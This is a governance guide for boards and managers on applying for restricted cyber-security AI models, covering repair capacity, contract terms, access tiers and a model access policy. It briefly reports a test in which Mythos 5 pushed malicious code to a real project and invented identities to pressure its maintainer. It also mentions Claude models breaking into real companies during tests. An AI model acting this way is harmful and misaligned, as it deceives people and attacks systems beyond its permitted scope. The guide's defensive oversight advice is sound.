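A board can decide by asking five questions in order: what public models cannot do for the organisation, whether staff could fix the problems a stronger model finds, what the organisation would have to promise, what it would risk, and what happens if it does not apply. The board can answer the first two without lawyers, and those answers can be enough to settle the decision.

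### What public models leave undone

Management should give the board a list of security tasks that a public model refused or failed, and explain what work stopped as a result. Without this information, the board cannot tell whether the organisation needs the restricted model or is only curious about a famous product.

For many organisations, the list will be short. As of 21 November 2026, OpenAI considered its standard models suitable for threat modelling, secure code review, patching and general network defence. A company that mainly wants to check its own code before release can do so without applying.

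Approval also may not stop the refusals on the list. Daybreak Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, so if a team applies for Blue because one of those models refused its requests, the model will still refuse them after approval.

Running costs matter too. Tapestry Networks' *AI, Mythos, and the cybersecurity inflection point* (2026), a summary of discussions among directors and executives, quotes one participant as saying that even organisations with access could not afford to run Mythos full time. The same participant urged companies to build a testing system now, using whatever models they can get. This is good advice even for a company that intends to apply, because the system will produce the record of refusals and failures that the board needs, and the company can use it with a restricted model later.

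### Whether anyone can repair what it finds

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that using AI to look for software flaws can leave an organisation less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* summarises the guidance. The board therefore needs to know how much capacity the organisation has to fix flaws before it approves a search for more.

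A hypothetical electricity distributor with 9,000 staff writes some of its own software, including its billing system and the app its repair crews use. A scan with a restricted model reports 1,500 possible flaws, and reviewers confirm 60% of them, which leaves 900 to repair. The repairs would take 15 months at a rate of 60 a month, or six months at 150 a month.

Those times hold only if the programmers have nothing else to fix. Suppose ordinary scans and suppliers' warnings also reveal 40 new flaws a month.

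| Repairs a month | Time to clear 900 flaws with no new ones | Time with 40 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 months | 45 months |
| 150 | 6 months | About 8 months |
| 190 | Just under 5 months | 6 months |

The slower team has only 20 repairs a month to spare, so its backlog lasts almost four years. The board can turn this into a condition for applying. It first decides how long it will tolerate a confirmed flaw staying open, and then requires that:

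repairs a month ≥ new flaws a month + (confirmed flaws ÷ months allowed)

With a six-month limit, the distributor needs to make 40 + 900 ÷ 6, or 190, repairs a month. The 900 should include any existing backlog. Six months is a reasonable limit because leading open-weight models have trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by roughly four to seven months, after which attackers may be able to find the same flaws. The distributor has more time for its private code, which attackers normally cannot read, but a stolen list of findings would show them the flaws without a search.

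The distributor can also meet the condition by scanning less. If the first scan covers only systems that outsiders can reach, and reviewers confirm 90 flaws, the requirement falls to 40 + 90 ÷ 6, or 55 a month, which the slower team can manage. The NCSC recommends starting with these systems, and notes that attackers only ever use a small share of flaws. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while the American catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities grew by about 400. That proportion may rise as attackers get better models, and the catalogue includes only flaws that officials know have been exploited.

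#### What the calculation leaves out

Somebody has to check the reports before anyone repairs anything. If each check takes two hours, 1,500 reports take 3,000 hours, about a year's work for two people, and 1,200 of those hours go on false alarms. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a government pilot in which officials limited this work by choosing the scope carefully and filtering out low-confidence findings first. The remaining findings still had to go through the ordinary patching process.

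The distributor may be unable to repair some flaws. *Board and management briefing* (Bloch, Guyot and colleagues), a list of questions from the Australian law firm Allens, says directors should ask what protects industrial control systems that cannot receive patches. If 100 of the 900 flaws are in old substation equipment, hiring programmers won't help with those, and the distributor has to isolate or replace the equipment.

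However, one repair can remove many flaws. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, advises organisations to fix root causes and whole classes of vulnerability. If one change to how the billing system queries its database removed 50 flaws, the slower team would have done most of a month's work at once.

The board should also ask how many of the 900 flaws a public model would have found. In Anthropic's test on published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found about 91% as many as Mythos 5.2. If the same ratio held for the distributor, and the public model found nothing that Mythos missed, the public model would find about 820 of the 900. Fixing those would take the slower team nearly 14 months, even if no new flaws arrived. Finding the other 80 or so with the restricted model would help before then only if some were dangerous enough to fix ahead of the others.

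### What the applicant promises

One example of the contract is the addendum to the customer's main agreement that OpenAI included in the application form for its cyber programme. The terms below date from 9 August 2026, a day or two before OpenAI split the programme into Blue and Red. By 28 November, OpenAI had renamed the form *Request Daybreak Access* and may also have revised the terms, so an applicant's lawyers should work from the current text.

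#### Accuracy, internal use and notice

In the addendum, OpenAI requires the customer to warrant that its application is "true and correct in all respects" and to report any material change. Giving false information or failing to report such a change is a material breach. The employee who signs vouches for the answers only to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry. But the company's warranty has no such qualification, so an honest mistake could put the company in breach.

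The signatory also confirms that the company has given all required internal approvals. A security chief who submits the form before asking the board may have made a false statement.

Only the customer's own personnel may use the model, and only if they have a valid need. A company that relies on contractors or shares a security team with its subsidiaries should ask OpenAI in writing whether those people count as its own personnel. Because the programme covers only internal work, the electricity distributor could scan its own billing system but could not check the systems of the solar farms that sell it power, even as a favour.

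A customer that learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised access or misuse must tell OpenAI immediately. This includes cases where an employee uses the model for an unapproved purpose. OpenAI's biology programme allows 24 hours. In practice, somebody on the night shift needs authority to send the notice without waiting for the legal department.

#### Suspension and liability

OpenAI can take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business. It can end access without a refund, demand more documents or impose new conditions. The addendum includes no notice period or appeal.

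The indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, deserves the most attention. If someone uses the customer's approved credentials to violate the addendum, the customer must pay OpenAI's resulting legal fees and any damages OpenAI owes to a third party. The customer is also responsible for all activity under those credentials, which appears to include use by someone who stole them.

Business contracts often cap a customer's liability. Any such cap in the main agreement does not apply to the indemnity or the customer's other obligations under the addendum. A large customer that negotiated its main agreement may therefore lose a cap it secured.

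Suppose a thief uses the distributor's access key to hack a hospital, and the hospital wins $20 million from OpenAI. The distributor could owe the full amount even if it had spent only $100,000 on the model. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a board should assume before signing that the company would owe everything. It can ask management to negotiate a cap and to get the insurer to confirm in writing what the policy covers. If neither step limits the company's exposure, the board has to decide whether access is worth unlimited liability.

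The same clause matters when nobody intends harm. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic had disabled its public models' safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But if an OpenAI model did this under a customer's credentials, the customer would probably have to cover the resulting claims, because the addendum prohibits unauthorised attacks on live systems.

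### What the organisation risks after it gets access

Customers can lose access to a restricted model for reasons that have nothing to do with them, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises boards to assess the foreign ownership, control and influence of their AI suppliers. It wrote this guidance with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* noted that the guidance came after the American restrictions on Anthropic, although the guidance gives no reason for the advice.

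The distributor's board should allow engineers to depend on the model for scans, since losing access halfway through one would be a nuisance. It should forbid them from depending on the model to decide whether a control system is safe to reconnect after an attack, because losing access then would be far worse.

Staff could also scan somebody else's network by accident, and Bloch and colleagues tell directors to ask about this risk. A distributor's systems connect to power stations and neighbouring grids, so a test aimed at the wrong address could reach systems well outside the company. New Zealand's NCSC recommends running AI tools in an isolated test environment with only the permissions they need. It also warns that using an outside service may send source code and other sensitive information to the supplier, which could breach the organisation's contracts. That risk depends partly on the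 developer's data retention rules.

### If the board says no

An organisation that does not apply keeps its access to public models and still receives patches from its suppliers. It can also ask those suppliers whether they belong to Project Glasswing and how it will get the resulting fixes.

An organisation that decides not to apply still has repair work to do. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's NCSC was telling organisations of every size to prepare for a wave of patches. The slower team in the example would benefit from hiring more people to test and install patches even if it never used a restricted model, and it would need those people in place before the model could help.

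Declining is the better choice in several common situations:

- The organisation buys nearly all its software and cannot change the code. It can report a flaw, but its supplier has to write the patch.
- Its existing backlog already exceeds the board's time limit. The distributor with 60 repairs a month and 900 new findings is in this position unless it narrows the scan.
- It has no test copy of its critical systems, so a mistake by the model could interrupt a live service.
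- Public models complete the work on management's list, and the remaining refusals concern attacks that nobody in the organisation needs to carry out.

A service provider suits an organisation that needs the capability occasionally or lacks people to operate it. The distributor, for instance, may want one penetration test of its customer website each year, which is too little work to justify a permanent red team. Under one branch of its partner programme, OpenAI lets trained staff at an approved security firm operate the model and give customers the results. The firm holds the credentials and signs OpenAI's terms. It may try to pass the liability back to the distributor through its own contract, so the distributor's lawyers still need to review that contract. The distributor should also ask for proof that the firm has approval to serve clients.

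Hiring a provider or getting cheap access does little for an organisation that mainly lacks people to repair flaws. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised use. The distributor might qualify, but the credits would not pay for the engineers who have to test each patch before it is deployed on the grid.

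The case for applying is strong when the distributor can manage 190 repairs a month, has a list of refused tasks that matter and knows what its insurer will cover. Even then, the distributor should begin with one system. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends a narrow first project, with one named person to run it and another to review the results. If the board decides not to apply, it can record what would change its mind, such as a higher repair rate or a cap on liability, and reconsider if that happens.

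### The published advice to directors

Directors have received plenty of advice since April, mostly about their companies' exposure to attackers with strong AI models. Only two of the 20 questions Allens suggests for boards deal mainly with the company's own use of AI security tools. The Australian Signals Directorate poses four main questions, none about restricted models. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, warned companies in its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) that attackers would test their existing controls more often.

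McManus and Pollard (2026) come closer to addressing the decision in *What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom*, written for the NACD, an American association of company directors. They propose ten questions, including whether the company and its vendors take part in coalitions such as Glasswing and how the company will build AI searches for flaws into software development. They do not explain how a board should judge whether to join such a coalition. They also tell directors that Mythos is not a hacking tool, which is misleading because the model can write working exploits.

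In *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic's Mythos*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum, Zukis and Webb argue mainly that directors should check that their company can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. They compare the model to better medical screening, which found diseases earlier but also led to unnecessary treatment and overloaded clinics. They give no figure or formula for the check.

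In August 2026, Australia's financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, published *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed*, based on nine meetings with more than 380 organisations. Participants saw promise in defensive AI but said few organisations could yet use it in a controlled way at scale.

| Advice | First concern for directors | View of advanced AI for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zukis and Webb | Whether repair keeps up with discovery | Valuable if the organisation acts on the findings |
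| McManus and Pollard | Patching speed, insurance and directors' liability | Build it into software development as soon as possible |
| Bloch and colleagues | Exposure, legal duties and a record of decisions | Ask whether the company uses it and, if not, when it will |
| Tapestry Networks | Who is accountable for each control | Start now with the models available |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Exposed systems and known flaws | Adopt it in the medium term |
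| APRA and ASIC | Decisions to settle before a crisis | Promising, but no substitute for basic security |

The sharpest disagreement is over timing. McManus and Pollard want companies to adopt AI searches quickly, while the Australian Signals Directorate places defensive AI behind six other priorities, including replacing old systems and restricting unnecessary privileges. The agency's order is better for the electricity distributor, which has old equipment and a limited repair team. It suits a software company less well, because flaws in the company's software endanger its customers and its programmers can fix them directly.

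The advice also differs on how much detail a board should see. Zukis and Webb want directors to review newly discovered vulnerabilities and approve the repair timetable. An executive at one of Tapestry's meetings had told a board preoccupied with versions of Windows to ask instead who was responsible for fixing them. The executive was right, because a board can approve a time limit for repairs and ask who missed it, but no board can usefully discuss 900 flaws.

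Another participant suggested three measures for board reports:

- The organisation repairs 95% of known vulnerabilities within the agreed time.
- 95% of its security controls work as intended.
- It detects and contains every incident within 24 hours.

The first would quickly expose the distributor's problem. With a six-month limit and no other work, the slower team would have repaired 360 of the 900 flaws (40%) on time.

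None of this advice comes with evidence that boards following it suffered fewer breaches. Some of the writers have a commercial interest. Pollard, for example, is a partner at Control Risks, which advises companies on digital risk and helps fund the NACD. Tapestry's participants are anonymous and not always reliable. One said OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had no guardrails, but the model refused many requests in OpenAI's own test.

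### What the board keeps for itself

*AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) explains company law in the US state of Delaware, which gives directors considerable freedom over whether to apply. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a strategic decision unless the directors were grossly negligent. Inattention is the greater danger, because under the Caremark doctrine directors may be personally liable if they never set up a system for reporting serious risks, or set one up and consciously ignored it.

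A board that examines the distributor's repair rate and declines to apply is therefore in a much safer position than one that never discusses the subject. McManus and Pollard predict that, after a breach, boards will be asked whether they required management to use available AI. That may happen, but Bafus and colleagues' account suggests that a reasoned refusal would usually be defensible. Directors elsewhere have other duties. In Australia, for example, the prudential regulator APRA expects boards to maintain sufficient AI literacy, according to Corrs' *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. Wherever the company is based, the minutes should record the figures the board saw and the reasons for its decision.

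Day-to-day work belongs to management. A sensible division for the distributor would be:

| Matter | The board decides | Management decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | How long a serious flaw may stay open | Which flaws to repair first, and how |
| Programme | Whether to apply, and for which tier | Which tasks to start with, and which staff take part |
| Liability | The largest loss it will accept | How to negotiate terms and arrange insurance |
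| Systems | Which systems the model must never reach | How to isolate and supervise it |
| Dependence | Which services must work without the model | Which fallback tools to keep |
| Reporting | Which figures it wants, and how often | How to collect them |

APRA and ASIC advise boards to settle in advance matters such as risk appetite, reliance on suppliers and the authority to escalate, because an attack may leave no time for a meeting. The full board should approve the application and the limits. A committee can then review progress each quarter, including the number of confirmed flaws, how many are overdue, any notices sent to the developer and any time the model went beyond its permitted systems.

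Management should be able to switch the model off at any time without the board's agreement, but should need that agreement to switch it back on after a serious breach.

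## Deciding who inside the organisation gets access

After a developer approves an organisation, management has to choose who in it gets access. The usual principle is least privilege, under which each person gets only the access their work needs. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* gives the US government's wording, which applies the principle to users and "processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent is one of these processes. A red teamer may have permission to attack the billing system, but the agent she uses for the job doesn't need to read her email.

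### Five tests for each person

Almost everyone who asks for a restricted model believes they need it, so asking whether they need it won't settle many requests. A manager can instead apply five narrower tests and refuse anyone who fails any of them.

- **A named task.** The applicant describes a piece of work and what a public model refused or failed to do. Wanting to keep up with AI is not a task, and neither is being head of security.
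- **Authority over the target.** Whoever controls the system has agreed to the work in writing. An engineer who looks after a data link to a neighbouring grid may control only one end of it.
- **Competence to judge the output.** The applicant can tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake. A manager can check this with ten old reports, some of them false alarms, whose correct answers the team already knows.
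- **Secure equipment.** The applicant works on a company-managed device and signs in with a method that a fake login page cannot capture.
- **No simpler tool.** A public model, an ordinary scanner or a lower access tier would not do the job.

An analyst who wants Red Team Access to examine a suspicious email attachment fails the last test, because Anthropic's lower tier already covers malware analysis. A junior tester may have a good task and the right laptop but be unable to judge whether an exploit proves anything. She can still learn by working beside someone who can and who signs off her findings.

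Managers are most likely to skip the competence test, since it takes an afternoon and may embarrass a colleague. The test matters because Claude often rates flaws as more serious than human reviewers do, and a user who forwards every alarming report creates days of work for the programmers.

### The case for letting more people in

Strict rules that limit access to a small group of users will leave flaws unfound. Fourteen red teamers cannot know the billing code as well as the people who wrote it, and they will not always be available. OpenAI similarly argues that defenders in general have a narrowing window to prepare and should get advanced models before attackers use them widely. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells those models, but the point about time is sound.

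Heavy restrictions can also drive staff to tools the company doesn't control. In *Your sanctioned AI is dumber than the one your staff use*, Gibbons (2026), who advises companies on AI adoption, argues that companies strip context, memory and tools from their approved AI, and disappointed staff go back to unapproved versions. He was writing about ordinary workplace AI, but the same problem could easily arise with restricted models, because Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access on a personal plan. An analyst could get approved on her own plan and paste in her employer's code, and the company would have no logs and no way to end her access.

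Answering requests quickly is the best protection against this. If the security chief decides within two working days and explains each refusal, staff have less reason to go around the rules. The company can also restrict where the model can connect while still giving it enough information about the system it is testing.

People without access to the model can still benefit from its findings. Developers can ask an approved colleague to scan their code, or get an automated security review when they propose a change. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes reviews that appear on a pull request, the page where programmers discuss a change before accepting it. Anyone who can see the pull request can read the findings, so on a public project outsiders could learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

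Giving more people direct access makes sense when they will also fix the problems they find. If they only add to the backlog, the company has more accounts to protect and gains little.

### Assigning the distributor's staff

The electricity distributor has 120 security staff, including 14 red teamers, and 40 developers. Six people in its IT department administer its organisation in Claude Console, where customers manage their use of Anthropic's API. The table applies the five tests to an invented breakdown of the security staff and developers.

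| Group | People | Access | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers | 14 | Red Team | They attack the company's own systems with permission |
| Security operations and incident response | 34 | Defense | They investigate alerts and break-ins |
| Vulnerability management | 18 | Defense | They confirm and rank reported flaws |
| Detection and malware analysis | 12 | Defense | They study malicious code and write rules to spot it |
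| Control system security | 16 | Defense | They check flaws on test copies of substation equipment |
| Account management | 14 | None | They create and remove accounts |
| Audit, compliance and training | 12 | None | They work from finished reports |
| Developers who repair security flaws | 10 | Defense | They have to reproduce a flaw to show that a repair works |
| Other developers | 30 | None | Public models can review their code and patch known issues |

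Of the 106 security staff outside the red team, 80 get Defense Access and 26 get no access. The 10 developers also get Defense Access, for a total of 90 people.

Anthropic suggests giving Defense Access more widely, to the rest of the security team and to developers and other employees who do security or security-adjacent work. The tier has no default user limit, so the distributor could admit all 146 people outside the red team. But the 56 it leaves out have no task that a public model refuses, and any of them can apply when such a task comes up.

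#### How many developers to admit

The distributor's repair rate is a good guide to how many developers it should give access to. Suppose it has reached the 190 repairs a month that the board required. Ordinary scans and suppliers' warnings take up 40 of those, leaving 150 for flaws found with the restricted model. If the 18 vulnerability specialists and 10 developers each confirm five flaws a month, the distributor will have 140 to repair, which is just within its capacity. Adding the other 30 developers would bring the total to 290, and the backlog would grow by 140 a month.

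But developers can also fix flaws. If each of the 30 fixed five a month, on top of the existing 190 repairs, the backlog would stop growing. The distributor should therefore admit more developers as it frees time for them to make repairs.

Each new user also increases the risk of a leak. At the invented rate used earlier, a 1 in 1,000 chance per person each year, the distributor has about a 10% chance of at least one leak a year from the 110 people who have access or administer it. Admitting the other 56 would raise that to about 15%.

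#### The Red Team seats

Anthropic counts every organisation administrator towards the user limit for Red Team Access. The distributor therefore uses 20 of its 75 seats, 14 for red teamers and six for administrators who might not do any testing.

The distributor has 55 empty seats, but it may give Red Team Access only to members of the team named in its application. If a well-meaning manager tried to give the tier to all 120 security staff, the distributor would need 126 seats. Every workspace would then lose its programme access until the number fell below the limit, possibly in the middle of a red-team test.

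Anthropic doesn't explain why administrators count, but it is probably because they can add themselves to a workspace. They fail the named-task test, but a thief could still get access through their accounts. Three administrators would be enough to cover holidays and illness, and would reduce the total to 17 seats. The distributor should give those three the same background checks and secure devices as the red team.

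#### Why running a grid is not enough for Specialized Access

Anthropic grants Specialized Access according to the work a team does. Many people depend on a distributor, but most of its security staff investigate alerts and fix flaws, which Defense Access covers. Its red teamers mainly attack the billing system, the website and the repair crews' app, work that Red Team Access covers.

The distributor can probably prove that it is authorised to test its own substations, as this tier requires. But it can't list many tasks that Red Team Access, the lower tier, blocks until its red team has used that tier for a while. The importance of the grid is also a reason for caution, because a model that acted outside its scope there could do more damage.

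If four testers keep getting blocked when they attack a laboratory copy of a substation controller, the distributor could apply for access for those four alone. Together with six administrators, they would take 10 of the 25 seats.

Being a grid operator helps the distributor's application for Red Team Access, because it can cite a security obligation that applies to its sector instead of an ISO certificate or a bug bounty programme. It also has to supply its listing in the sector's registry.

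### From request to removal

When a red teamer asks to test the login system of the app that repair crews use, her request should leave a record that someone outside the team can follow later.

#### Approval and scope

A red team member who wants access names the task, and the manager responsible for the app confirms in writing that she may attack it. The red team's leader then approves the request, and an administrator switches on her access. When the leader wants access, the security chief decides. Dividing the steps this way means that a careless or dishonest employee can't get access unless at least one colleague goes along with it. Texas A&M University's *AC-6 Least Privilege* similarly tells staff to consider separation of duties when they raise anyone's privileges.

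OpenAI builds part of this separation into its product. Daybreak is off by default, and only an owner of the whole API organisation can switch it on, not the owner of a single project, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. This gives no protection if the organisation's owner is also the tester.

The written scope for the crew app would give the address of the test server, the dates, and the name of someone who can stop the work at any hour. It would allow attempts to bypass the login and read invented customer accounts. It would forbid contact with the live app, the dispatch system and real customers' records.

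An agent can ignore a written scope, so the distributor also has to enforce it through settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles for Codex, its coding agent, that set which files a command may read or change and which network addresses it may reach. These profiles apply to commands that Codex runs locally, so the distributor should put the same list of addresses in its firewall to cover other network traffic.

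#### Workspaces and logins

The red team needs a separate workspace from the defenders, so that an incident responder doesn't get looser safeguards by accident. Anthropic doesn't let customers assign programme access to the default workspace, and OpenAI has the same rule for default API projects. The distributor should avoid Anthropic's Team plan, because approval on that plan applies to every user. If it wants access on Claude Enterprise, it also has to apply separately, because Anthropic treats Console and Claude accounts as separate organisations.

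Access can be turned on only when it is needed. In Codex, users who sign in with ChatGPT have to turn on Daybreak before making a request, so an analyst can leave it off and keep the standard safeguards for routine work.

OpenAI requires single sign-on for Daybreak Red, so the employer can control every login through one system. The distributor should give each user two hardware keys, so that losing one doesn't lock the user out. The keys also satisfy Anthropic's rule on phishing-resistant logins. On individual accounts, OpenAI makes people who start recovery with a recovery key wait 48 hours, which is too long for an incident responder during a break-in. The employer's own recovery process may be faster, but a spare key is cheap enough to be worth providing anyway.

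#### Test systems and risky actions

OpenAI advises customers to run security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to test this isolation regularly. Before each project, the red teamer can try to reach an outside server from the test network. If she can reach one, the agent could too. This check takes a few minutes and could catch the kind of misconfiguration that led Claude models to break into real companies during tests.

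*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company controls its staff's coding agents. Codex can write only to approved folders. It can connect to expected websites, cannot connect to blocked ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set these requirements, and users cannot override them. Staff can let Codex run common harmless commands without asking, because a person who receives hundreds of approval requests a day will soon stop reading them.

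A second AI system reviews many of the requests that go beyond these limits. It can approve low-risk actions by itself, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. That may be reasonable for writing software, but the distributor should require someone other than the person running the test to approve any action that reaches outside the test network, changes a live system or uses a real employee's password. OpenAI also tells Daybreak customers to keep people involved in high-impact findings and repairs.

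#### Logs and incident notice

Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but they rarely show why. So OpenAI also records users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of the agent's actions, and which network connections the system allowed or blocked. If the agent contacted the live crew app, an investigator could see whether the red teamer had asked it to.

The distributor should store these logs where the red team cannot alter them. The logs will describe unrepaired flaws, so only a few investigators should be able to read them. Barber, in *Access Management*, advises electricity companies to check access logs regularly for unusual behaviour, misused credentials and accounts they should close. She works for Texas RE, which monitors compliance with grid reliability standards.

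Any employee who suspects misuse should tell the duty manager, who suspends access before investigating. OpenAI's August terms required customers to report suspected misuse immediately. Anthropic gives no deadline on its programme page, so the distributor should have its lawyers check the terms it accepted. An internal deadline of one hour would be sensible for both companies.

#### Review and removal

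For electricity companies, the deadlines in *CIP-004-7* are a useful starting point for managing access to AI models. *CIP-004-7* is a North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) security standard for staff who can reach important grid control systems. It was not written for AI models, and it covers only some distributors, such as those with systems that can automatically cut off at least 300 megawatts of demand.

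| Control | NERC's rule for covered grid systems | Recommended rule for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Match accounts to approval records | Every calendar quarter | Every calendar quarter |
| Check that each person's privileges are still necessary | Every 15 months | Every calendar quarter |
| Remove remote access when someone leaves | Within 24 hours | Before they leave the building |
| Remove access after a transfer | By the end of the day after the company decides it is unnecessary | On the day of the transfer |
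| Change shared passwords on certain systems | Within 30 days | Allow no shared accounts |
| Train staff | Before access, then every 15 months | Before access, then whenever the rules change |

Fifteen months is far too long between checks on who has access to a restricted model. Anthropic's current tiers are two months old, and a red teamer may finish a project in a week. The shorter deadlines are also easier to meet, because closing a model account takes minutes and won't interrupt the electricity supply.

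Removing somebody from a ChatGPT workspace may not end their access to the model, because OpenAI manages access through API projects separately. An administrator has to check both. An API key belongs to a project, so a former employee who copied one may still be able to use the model. The administrator should replace any key that person could have seen, then allow about 15 minutes for changes to project settings to take effect.

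NERC allows exceptions to some of its approval and training rules in emergencies. The distributor needs an emergency exception too, because an intruder may arrive at night while the security chief is asleep. The duty manager could approve 24 hours of Defense Access for somebody who has already completed the training, and the chief could review the decision the next morning.

### Contractors, outside testers and client work

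A contractor who works inside the security team should pass the same five tests as an employee and have a personal account that ends with the contract. NERC requires companies to verify that contractors have had equivalent identity and criminal record checks, and the criminal check must cover seven years. The distributor can use the same checks for Red Team Access, since Anthropic requires background checks but doesn't specify on its programme page how far back they must go. The distributor also has to list the contractor as part of the named team.

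Giving contractors access requires care because a contractor's access played a part in April's leak of Mythos Preview, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns*.

An outside testing firm uses its own approval, so the distributor gives it only a written scope and a test system.

If the distributor wants to do security work for clients, Anthropic's separate application requires a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off. The distributor can continue to run an ordinary service for customers in another Console workspace that has no programme access.

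The June directive recounted by GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, showed that nationality can also affect the list of users. The distributor should have at least two people able to do each essential task, preferably of different nationalities.

### A model policy

The distributor could adopt the following policy. "Required" means Anthropic or OpenAI demands the rule for at least one tier. "Recommended" means the rule goes beyond their published demands, and "mixed" means only part of the clause is required.

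| Clause | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use a restricted model only for a named task that no simpler tool can do. | Every extra account is one more that somebody can steal or misuse. | Mixed: OpenAI's August terms required a valid need |
| The person responsible for a system agrees in writing before anyone tests it. | The model cannot check whether a user has permission. | Mixed: authorisation is required, writing is recommended |
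| Users first show that they can tell real findings from false ones. | False alarms take time away from repairs. | Recommended |
| Nobody approves or switches on their own access. | Misuse then takes more than one person. | Recommended |
| Each tier has its own workspace, and only the named team joins the Red Team workspace. | Staff do not gain looser safeguards by accident. | Required by Anthropic |
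| Red Team users sign in with phishing-resistant methods on company devices. | A stolen password alone is useless. | Required by Anthropic |
| Attack tests run on isolated copies with limited network access. | An agent that exceeds its scope cannot reach customers or the grid. | Mixed: Anthropic requires network controls for Red Team Access |
| A second person approves any action that leaves the test network, changes a live system or uses real credentials. | The person running a test may miss a dangerous step. | Mixed: OpenAI requires human involvement in high-impact findings and repairs |
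| The company logs prompts, approvals, actions and connections where users cannot alter them. | Investigators can see what happened and who asked for it. | Recommended |
| Staff report suspected misuse at once. The duty manager suspends access and notifies the developer within an hour. | Early suspension limits the damage. | Mixed: OpenAI's August terms required immediate notice |
| The security chief reviews every user each quarter. | People often keep access after their work ends. | Recommended |
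| Access ends on the day a person leaves, changes role or finishes the task. | An unused account still attracts thieves. | Recommended |
| In an emergency, the duty manager may give a trained person Defense Access for 24 hours. | Intruders do not wait for office hours. | Recommended |
| Contractors have personal accounts, and outside testing firms use their own approval. | The company can trace each action to one person or firm. | Mixed: Anthropic expects outside firms to apply themselves |
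| Nobody uses the company's access for clients without the developer's separate approval. | The company could lose its own access. | Required by both |
| Staff do not use personal approvals for company work. | The company cannot monitor or close a personal account. | Recommended |

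## Writing a policy that covers later models

Suppose the distributor had written its policy in early June 2026 and named the two models it covered, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber. By December, Anthropic had released three successors to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had announced that it would retire GPT-5.5-Cyber. The security chief would have had to rewrite the policy several times or let staff use models it didn't mention. A policy lasts longer if its duties depend on what a model can do and how the company uses it.

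### How the rules changed in 2026

Changes to models, tiers and terms would each have caught out a policy that relied on names:

- **12 June:** Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 after the US export directive, and the first approved American customers waited two weeks to get it back. Any procedure that depended on Mythos 5 stopped working.
- **22 June:** OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable without renaming it, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A manager who had approved it on 1 June had approved a weaker model.
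- **August:** OpenAI split Daybreak into Blue and Red, so an approval for "Daybreak" no longer settled which safeguards applied.
- **29 September:** OpenAI added a description of "dots", its always-on agents, to the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra. They run on Astra, so a policy that approved Astra for answering questions would also have let in an agent that works around the clock.
- **6 October:** Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers. Its earlier rules covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier also includes Mythos and future models.
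- **8 October:** Anthropic (2026) launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers models, on-site engineers and threat research to people who protect the equipment behind power grids, water systems and transport. The distributor had another programme to consider two days after the new tiers opened.
- **1 February 2027:** OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API.

Access rules can change between point releases of a model. According to OpenAI's help page, as of 30 November, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6.1 Sol, it does so only if the user's organisation also has approval for Red. On GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue has no effect, and the user has to switch on Red. A policy that let analysts use "Sol with Blue" would therefore cover three different arrangements.

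Applying strict rules to only one family of models doesn't work either, because a model from another family may be more capable. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 at multi-stage cyber operations (67.6% to 61.7%), rediscovering published vulnerabilities (81.3% to 78.3%) and designing proteins (82.6% to 79.1%). If the distributor had strict rules for Mythos and ordinary ones for Opus, its red team could have used the more capable model under the ordinary rules.

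Some names don't refer to a fixed model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes an API alias that stands for the company's most advanced cybersecurity models. A program that calls the alias could start using a newer model without anyone at the distributor changing the code. Engineers should call a specific model by its ID instead.

### Four questions to ask about any model

The distributor can ask the same four questions about every model, and attach different duties to each answer.

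| Question | Where the distributor finds the answer | What the answer decides |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The developer's risk rating, outside tests and a short trial | Who may use it, and what they need to know first |
| Which safeguards has the developer removed? | The approval and the rules of the tier | Who approves each task, and how closely someone reviews the logs |
| How independently does it act? | The settings of the tool that runs it | When a person has to check or approve its work |
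| What can it reach? | Firewalls, accounts and data permissions | How to isolate it, and whose agreement the user needs |

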